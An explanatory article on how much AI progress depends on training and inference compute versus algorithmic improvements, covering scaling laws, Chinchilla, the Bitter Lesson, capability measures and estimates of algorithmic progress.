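# How far AI progress depends on computing power, and whether AI is a useful product or a transformative technology

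## The two questions and the ideas needed to follow them

AI forecasting means estimating how capable artificial intelligence will become, how soon, and with what effects on the economy and society. Much of the disagreement in the field comes from two questions. The first is how much of the gain in AI capability comes from more computing power rather than from better algorithms and data, and whether the dependence on computing power will last. The second is whether AI will be a useful product that people have to keep directing and checking, a technology like electricity that spreads through the economy over decades, or something that changes history on the scale of the industrial revolution.

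Forecasters ask the two questions together because an answer to either one constrains the other. Computing power, or compute, is the input that outsiders can count most easily, since companies announce data centres years before they open. If capability follows compute, construction plans help predict what AI will be able to do, and a shortage of chips, electricity or money would delay any transformation. The supply of money depends in turn on how much economic value AI produces. A tool that saves office workers an hour a week may never pay for training runs that keep growing, whereas a technology that does a large share of the economy's work could. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, describes developers as betting that compute will stay important, with hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment announced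 on that expectation.

### How a model is made and used

The dispute is mostly about large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

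Training begins with pretraining. A large cluster of chips runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the resulting model as a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent here, because a token to which the model gave probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. According to Pachocki, pretraining creates the model's abilities and the later steps mostly draw them out.

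The most important of those later steps is reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, often one in mathematics or programming where a computer can check the answer. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, treats reinforcement learning as the second stage of training and says this stage also teaches a model to behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

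Running the finished model is called inference. Each token of output takes another pass through the model, so a long answer takes more compute than a short one. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues credit this extra inference compute with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

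The common unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The number of FLOP measures the total amount of calculation, not its speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 chips about a month if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Engineers use a rule of thumb to estimate the cost of each stage. Pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and inference about 2. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters and a training text of 15 trillion tokens:

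- Pretraining costs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A plain answer of 500 tokens costs about 10¹⁴ FLOP.
- An answer that comes after 20,000 tokens of reasoning costs about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, some forty times as much.

Reasoning training has no such simple rule, because the compute it uses depends on how many attempts the developer has the model make. Each attempt uses inference compute first and training compute afterwards. Developers rarely publish the total. A LessWrong comment titled *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* put the reasoning training of xAI's Grok 4 at nearly the scale of its pretraining, but this is an outsider's estimate and gives no FLOP figure.

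### Three measures of progress

To evaluate claims about AI progress, we need to measure how much compute improves AI models, and most of the evidence relies on three such measures. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, has a score on each.

**Pretraining loss** measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text that it did not see in training. It is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in the test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives o3's loss on OpenAI's curve as 0.902. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities o3 gave to the correct tokens was about 41%, compared with about 37% for GPT-3.5 (a loss of 0.99) and 47% for a later model (0.76).

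These differences look tiny. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Readers can't compare raw losses between companies, because OpenAI tests its models on its own program code and developers use different data. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's curve and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761 on OpenAI's, but this is not evidence that Claude predicts text three times as well. Loss also can't fall below a certain level, because some of any text is unpredictable, and OpenAI does not know how much.

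The measure also misses whatever happens after pretraining. GPT-4o has almost the same loss as o3, at 0.904, and is a much weaker model.

**The Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI) does register that difference, because it is built from test results of finished models. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, is useful only for a while: early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale with the formula

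score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 results from 179 models. Two models that never sat the same test can still be compared, so long as other models link their tests.

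On the paper's own scale, o3 scores 2.51 and the original GPT-4 scores 1.60. For an imaginary benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3, the formula gives o3 82% and GPT-4 23%. The published index rescales the numbers to make them easier to read. On AECI, Anthropic's internal version, o3 scores 149 and GPT-4o scores 127, according to 机器之心. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, and a single number can't show how a model's performance varies across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

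**The time horizon** is an attempt to measure AI ability in a unit people can picture, the time a task takes human experts. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed experts on software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted an S-shaped curve for each model relating its chance of success to the time the humans took. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve gives a 50% chance of success. For o3 it was about 110 minutes.

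The 110-minute figure for o3 describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model could work alone. Models that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

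Time horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to figures collected in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). But the longest horizons are poorly measured. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Critics also dispute what succeeding half the time on tidy software tasks implies about ordinary work.

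The measures overlap a good deal. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit.

### Four meanings of "tied to compute"

People who say that AI progress is tied to compute may have any of four claims in mind:

1. New frontier capabilities need ever larger training runs.
2. A given capability always costs about the same amount of compute.
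3. Finding better algorithms itself takes compute, for experiments.
4. The compute available for inference limits how widely people can use AI.

These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The belief that the frontier needs ever larger training runs has the longest history. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that growing amounts of compute drove steady AI progress for most of five years, until headlines in the autumn of 2024 declared that scaling was dead. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people on its release in February 2025, which seemed to confirm the headlines. Lawmakers had also relied on the belief in scaling. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that planned rules for frontier AI largely assumed that larger-scale pretraining was the path to more advanced systems. Laws in California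 and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to identify frontier models.

Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 make it difficult to maintain that each advance in AI has needed a training run of a new order of magnitude. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less, and that the models below this threshold included some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates put the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If those estimates are right, most of the 2026 Claude models, though much stronger, came from runs less than five times as large. Some of the others may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a bigger run with the same methods would presumably have produced a better model still.

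The idea that a capability requires a fixed amount of compute holds up less well. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on standardised hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time needed fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, over 82 recorded improvements. Some of that gain may come from using the chips more fully, which saves time without reducing the FLOP required, and the model is tiny by commercial standards.

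The compute needed for existing capabilities can fall while the compute needed for new ones rises. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third each year, and a developer wants a model that would have required twelve times the compute of last year's largest run with last year's methods. With this year's methods, the new model needs a run four times as large as last year's, while reproducing last year's best model takes only a third of the compute it originally used. The fact that others can imitate last year's models with less compute therefore does not settle whether the leading developers still need to scale up.

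Finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. Contributors to the speedrun told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, and testing those ideas used compute too. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, but also that compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning consume so much of it. These views are compatible because "progress depends on compute" is more than one claim: the first view is about the compute for a single training run, and the second is about the compute for research as a whole.

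Inference compute matters most for the question about consequences. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems in February 2026. If each of them drew 10,000 tokens a week from the imaginary model above, their use would take 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a week and exceed the compute used for pretraining in under seven weeks. Long reasoning, or agents that work for hours on a single job, would shorten that to days. A model could therefore be able to do much of the economy's work while its owner lacked the chips to run it on more than a fraction of that work.

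A technology can be both a product and transformative. Electricity was sold by the meter and needed trained people to run it safely, and it still remade industry. Likewise, an AI system that needs a lot of checking could have very large effects in total. A system could also need hardly any checking but be useful only for work that matters little.

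## How performance depends on training compute

Before a developer pays for a large training run, it can estimate how well the finished model will predict text. The estimate comes from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many smaller runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one to more than 400 models at DeepMind:

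L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants, with fitted values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because some of any text is unpredictable. Its value depends on the text and how software splits it into tokens, so 1.69 cannot be compared with the losses below 1 that OpenAI reports on its own code.

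A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. The exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink, and A and B determine how large they are to begin with.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so total compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the 6 by counting operations. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

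### The best balance of model size and data

With a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, looked for the balance that gives the lowest loss. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found smooth trends. Doubling the number of parameters, for example, cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network had little effect, even when they changed the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40.

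"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended spending most new compute on larger models. Given ten times the compute, a developer should make the model more than five times larger and use less than twice as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that these models were much too large for their compute budgets. They estimated the best balance of parameters and tokens in three ways: by finding the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, by varying model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets to find the minimum loss, and by fitting the formula above. All three methods suggested that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

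Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the parameters. Engineers lower it gradually, and a run reaches its best loss only once the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. They had also used very small models, many with under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

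DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly as much compute as Gopher. The fitted formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Gopher's model-size term is slightly lower (0.05 against 0.08), but its data term is much higher (0.25 against 0.16). On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of model size and data, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. These were also the only two runs at that scale.

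The formula's original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the constants fitted the points badly and implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had used 20 and the other two methods also gave about 20. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published paper made the errors worse. The corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366) are consistent with 20 tokens per parameter.

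| Source | Ten times the compute should buy |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.4 times the parameters, 1.9 times the tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest loss at each compute level | 3.2 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original formula | 2.9 times the parameters, 3.5 times the tokens |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected formula | 3.3 times the parameters, 3.1 times the tokens |

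A business is often better off with a smaller model trained on more tokens than with the lowest-loss model for the same training compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. For example, the imaginary model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens has 150 tokens per parameter. Under the corrected constants, the lowest-loss model for the same compute would have nearly 300 billion parameters. Its loss would be only about 0.007 lower, but each token it produced would cost about three times as much.

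### Why steady gains need exponentially growing compute

Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla, multiplies the compute by ten and splits the increase evenly. N and D each become √10, or about 3.16, times larger. With the original exponents, the model-size term falls to 3.16^−0.34, or 68%, of its former value, and the data term falls to 3.16^−0.28, or 72%. E stays where it was. Repeating the step gives the following figures:

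| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.778 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about 29% of the reducible loss, meaning the loss above E. To keep removing the same percentage every year, a developer has to increase its compute exponentially. Lowering the loss by the same absolute amount each time requires compute to grow even faster. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072. A second fall of 0.072 would require multiplying compute by about 35, and a third would require multiplying it again by more than 3,000.

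If the developer always picks the best balance, the two terms combine into one that shrinks as C^−κ, where κ = αβ/(α + β). The original exponents give κ ≈ 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. The corrected exponents, which come from the same experiments, give κ ≈ 0.178 and a factor of about 49.

Data has to grow too. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a well-balanced model with 10 trillion parameters would need around 216 trillion tokens, and they thought larger datasets would help only if the quality stayed high. The formula assumes the model sees almost all of its text only once, so it doesn't cover cases where a developer runs short of text and repeats it many times.

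Exponentially growing compute can come from exponentially growing budgets, or from more calculation for the same money and electricity. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that scaling can't continue without repeated gains of the latter kind. The argument separates logical compute, the calculation that a plain version of the model would need, from the energy it takes to carry it out:

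energy = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency here covers chips, lower-precision arithmetic, network designs that skip unneeded calculation, and software that keeps the chips busy. The scaling law determines how much logical compute a given loss needs, and efficiency determines how much energy that compute takes. For a developer with a fixed amount of energy each year, Lu's equations with κ = 0.154 imply that 69% of the initial reducible loss would remain after ten years if efficiency never improved, 50% if it doubled every two years, and 41% if it doubled every 16 months.

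The arithmetic is sound, but efficiency gains are required only once budgets stop growing quickly. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and outside estimates for GPT-4, released less than three years later, are about sixty times higher. Efficiency that doubled every 16 months would have supplied roughly a fourfold increase in that time. OpenAI must have got most of the rest by using more chips for longer. Lu also counts better algorithms as efficiency gains, which fits some algorithms poorly. Chinchilla, for example, got a lower loss than Gopher from the same amount of calculation, rather than doing Gopher's calculation more efficiently.

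### The Bitter Lesson

A year before the first of these scaling laws, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton had already made a historical case for relying on compute. The argument of Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available within slightly more time than a typical research project takes.
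2. AI researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems. This helps at first, but later it stops helping and gets in the way.
3. Search and learning are general methods that keep improving as computation grows.
4. In the long run, therefore, general methods that exploit computation win by a large margin.

Sutton's evidence comes from four fields in which search or learning beat methods built on human expertise. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. About twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

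These cases are striking, but Sutton chose them, and his essay doesn't count the cases that went the other way. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine learning, describes the wider debate over scale and built-in structure as mostly assertion and isolated demonstrations.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to the premise about cheap computation within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he pointed out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of what fits on a chip, was slowing down, and that training already cost more than university departments could afford. Brooks was right about the cost, but training runs kept growing, largely because companies paid for them. So Sutton's conclusion has held up since 2019 partly because of company spending, which depends on investors and which his essay doesn't give as a reason.

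Brooks also argued that human ingenuity had only moved into designing the networks and preparing their data. Image-recognition networks work well because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, and people still choose the architecture and assemble the training data. This seems right, but it weakens Sutton's argument less than Brooks supposed. Sutton objects to building in knowledge about the subject, such as chess strategy, and accepts that modern vision networks have a few simple assumptions built in. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that as systems scale, their builders need to know less about proteins to predict how proteins fold, but that a system for that job still benefits from concentrating on proteins.

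Many people took a cruder message from the essay, that scale is all AI needs. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network design, treats scale as necessary but insufficient to explain recent progress. Sutton himself said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), that language models use massive computation but also depend on a great deal of human knowledge in the form of text. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the essay's lesson. Patel replied that language models could be the starting point for learning from experience. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 support Patel's view so far, although Sutton regards mathematics as a special case because a system can work out the consequences without observing the world.

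Scaling laws can't settle how far AI progress depends on compute, because a curve fitted to past methods doesn't show whether a better method exists. Kaplan and colleagues found trends that held over more than six orders of magnitude, but two years later Chinchilla beat models built on their advice without using more compute. More recently, the AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, which is around half of what GPT-3's pretraining used. Magic's method still has diminishing returns to compute, but it performs much better for a given amount of compute.

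Compute still matters. The fitted curves imply that, with any given method, a larger training run will give a lower loss, and Bengio and colleagues found that larger initial training runs were still improving models in early 2026.

### From loss to ability

A small drop in loss can be worth the money because it can reflect a large gain in ability. In the table above, a thousand times the compute lowers the loss by only 8%, but the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on a correct step of reasoning, and a better model raises the probability of those tokens from 10% to 80%. The average loss falls by only 0.01 × ln 8, or about 0.02, though the model has gone from usually failing at those steps to usually getting them right.

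Long tasks magnify small improvements further. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%.

The significance of a drop in loss also depends on how close the loss already is to E, the floor. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding random tokens to every test passage. The loss would rise by a constant but the model would be no worse, so the distance above the floor is a better measure of performance than the loss itself. OpenAI likewise expects that as its models approach the floor, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in ability. Estimates of the floor are uncertain, however. Chinchilla's loss was about 0.25 above E using the original constants, but only about 0.16 above it using the corrected ones, which leaves over a third less room for improvement.

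A forecaster who knew a model's future loss exactly would still not know what the model could do. The formula predicts only an average, and models with the same average loss can have very different abilities. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but scored lower on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. It got 32% in college mathematics against Gopher's 37%, but did better in the other mathematics subjects, such as high-school mathematics, where it got 32% against 24%. Some of the four drops may be chance, since each subject has a limited number of questions, but a forecaster could not have used the formula to predict which subjects would gain most.

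Kaplan and colleagues had warned of this in 2020, comparing the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without revealing the particular technologies behind it. OpenAI now associates fluent conversation with a loss of about 0.99 on its own test data, and productive written-out reasoning with about 0.91. But it matched abilities to losses only afterwards, and acknowledges that nobody could tell beforehand where the abilities would appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said more strongly that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the curve.

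## How algorithmic progress is measured

Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher is an example of algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. The name is slightly misleading because cleaner or better-chosen training text also counts. For this reason, Anson Ho of Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

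Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, because they can't count it directly as they can chips. They measure how much performance improved, work out how much of the improvement the extra compute would have produced with unchanged methods, and credit the rest to algorithms. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth in output. In both cases the residual also includes measurement errors, so if researchers miss some of the compute or misjudge how much it helps, they can mistake the error for algorithmic progress.

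### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the two sources of progress in one number:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that need a third as much compute as the base year's methods. The model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount the base year's methods would have needed for the same result.

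If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each factor's share of the growth can be calculated: ln 15 = ln 5 + ln 3, or 2.71 = 1.61 + 1.10. Physical compute accounts for 1.61/2.71 of the growth, or about 59%, and algorithms account for the other 41%.

This split is meaningful only if the two factors are independent. The threefold saving has to apply equally to small and large training runs, and methods have to improve just as fast when compute does not grow. If a new method saves little on small runs and a great deal on large ones, part of the saving exists only because compute grew, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the two. Most of the estimates below assume independence, although *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025)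 presents evidence against it.

### The falling cost of an old result

The simplest approach is to pick one level of performance and track how much less compute it takes to reach over time. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this at OpenAI for AlexNet, the network for identifying objects in photographs that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown took about a dozen later networks, mostly from public code, and measured how much compute each one used to reach that accuracy.

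By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as much calculation. The compute requirement halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, the original pace of Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times more efficient.

The result depends somewhat on how long AlexNet trained. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The rate also varies by task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold reduction in the computing power needed in only three years.

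"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates the growth in effective compute, which is the compute used multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000 times, and the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell by a factor of 25. Effective compute therefore grew about 7.5 million times. On a log scale, the increase in compute used accounts for about 80% of that growth.

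Hernandez and Brown thought that 25 was probably too low. They had defined effective compute as the compute that 2012 methods would need to match the systems of 2018, but they could only measure how much compute newer methods needed to reach a 2012 result. This leaves out the progress in achieving something for the first time, since no one knows how much compute the methods before AlexNet would have needed to match it. They suggested that new capabilities might account for another factor of 100 or more. An extra factor of 100 would cut compute's share to about 62%.

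### Estimates from text prediction

For language models, the best-known estimate comes from a statistical fit. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older collection. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and replaced the number of parameters N and training tokens D with "effective" versions that grow over time:

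N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, and Y₀ is the base year. The rates g and h describe how fast newer methods make better use of parameters and data. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, compute efficiency grows at the rate g + h. At a combined rate of 1.04 a year, for example, the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months.

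Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. This is the source of the often-repeated figure that efficiency improves 3 times a year. The uncertainty is large. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, and the version published at the NeurIPS conference gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Efficiency would improve 64 times a year if the halving time were 2 months, but only about 1.5 times if it were 22 months.

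If the central rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a million times over the same period, so it would account for 58% of the growth in effective compute. But no pair of models in the data shows a compute saving of even 10,000 times. The researchers also divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the predictions. Compute received between 60% and 95% of the credit.

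Developers adopted better methods and bigger training runs at the same time, so any such fit can't easily separate their effects. Ho has since acknowledged another problem, raised by the researcher Parker Whitfill. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, and they clearly don't. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating, because the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate.

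### Estimates from benchmark scores

Ho also led the 2025 "Rosetta Stone" paper, which put models on the capability scale behind the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues used these scores for a second estimate of algorithmic progress, with the formula

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that shared the same training recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each.

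The average value of k was 0.168, so doubling the compute, F, adds about 0.12 points of capability. Subtracting k ln F from the scores of the most capable models leaves b, the part of the score that compute doesn't account for, which rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Using the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models raised the estimate to about 9.

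The estimate depends heavily on the model family used to calculate k. It is a factor of 4 per year with k from Llama 2 alone and a factor of 20 with k from Llama 3.1. The same increase in compute raised capability less in the Llama 3.1 family, so more of the overall improvement is attributed to algorithms. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

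Aaron Scher published a higher estimate in December 2025, for language models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher identified every model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median across the scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher's overall judgement was 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

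The individual lines range from a twofold fall in compute each year to a 30,000-fold one. The 30,000-fold line covers models that scored at least 45, and it begins with the release of xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, according to outside estimates. Algorithms can't have improved that much in a week, so Anthropic probably already had more efficient methods than xAI.

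One reader objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Many people believe that the developers of both models used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would have made the models easy to catch up with. Scher removed both and reran the analysis. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, but the median was still 16-fold. Scores that neither model affected also showed falls of 16 to 26 times a year. The reader conceded the point, but noted that losing what was probably a single influential model had still moved the average a lot. This is a good reason to prefer the median. Scher and the reader also ended up closer than they had expected. The reader thought 3 times a year was too low for this kind of progress, and forecast a fall of about 13 times over the following year.

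### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Models compared | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Cheapest network at AlexNet's level | Image recognition | 1.7 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | All models with suitable data | Text prediction | 3 times |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models, leaving out distilled ones | Many benchmarks | 6 times |
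| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, including distilled ones | Ten benchmarks | 16 times (median) |

Much of the gap between Scher's figure and the others comes from the difference between catch-up and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models' capabilities that comes from better methods, with compute held fixed. Catching up can be much easier, because a follower knows the goal is achievable and can learn from the stronger model.

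One way to do this is distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier language model called BERT and used about 3% of the training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Distillation can reproduce an existing capability with much less compute, but it doesn't give the leading developer a better model than the one it is distilling. Scher's figure is therefore useful for predicting how soon developers with smaller budgets can match today's best models, but not for calculating effective compute at the frontier.

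The estimates also cover different stages of training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues considered only pretraining. Scher used the scores of finished models at their highest reasoning setting, but the compute figures mostly left out reasoning training and entirely left out inference. For example, Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the training compute. It was also more expensive to use because it wrote out far more reasoning before it answered, so part of the apparent reduction in training compute was a shift to inference compute.

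Benchmarks can exaggerate progress as well. Developers increasingly tune their models for popular tests, and some test questions leak into training data, so a newer model may match an older one's score without being as useful. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, because some of the gains carry over to other tasks.

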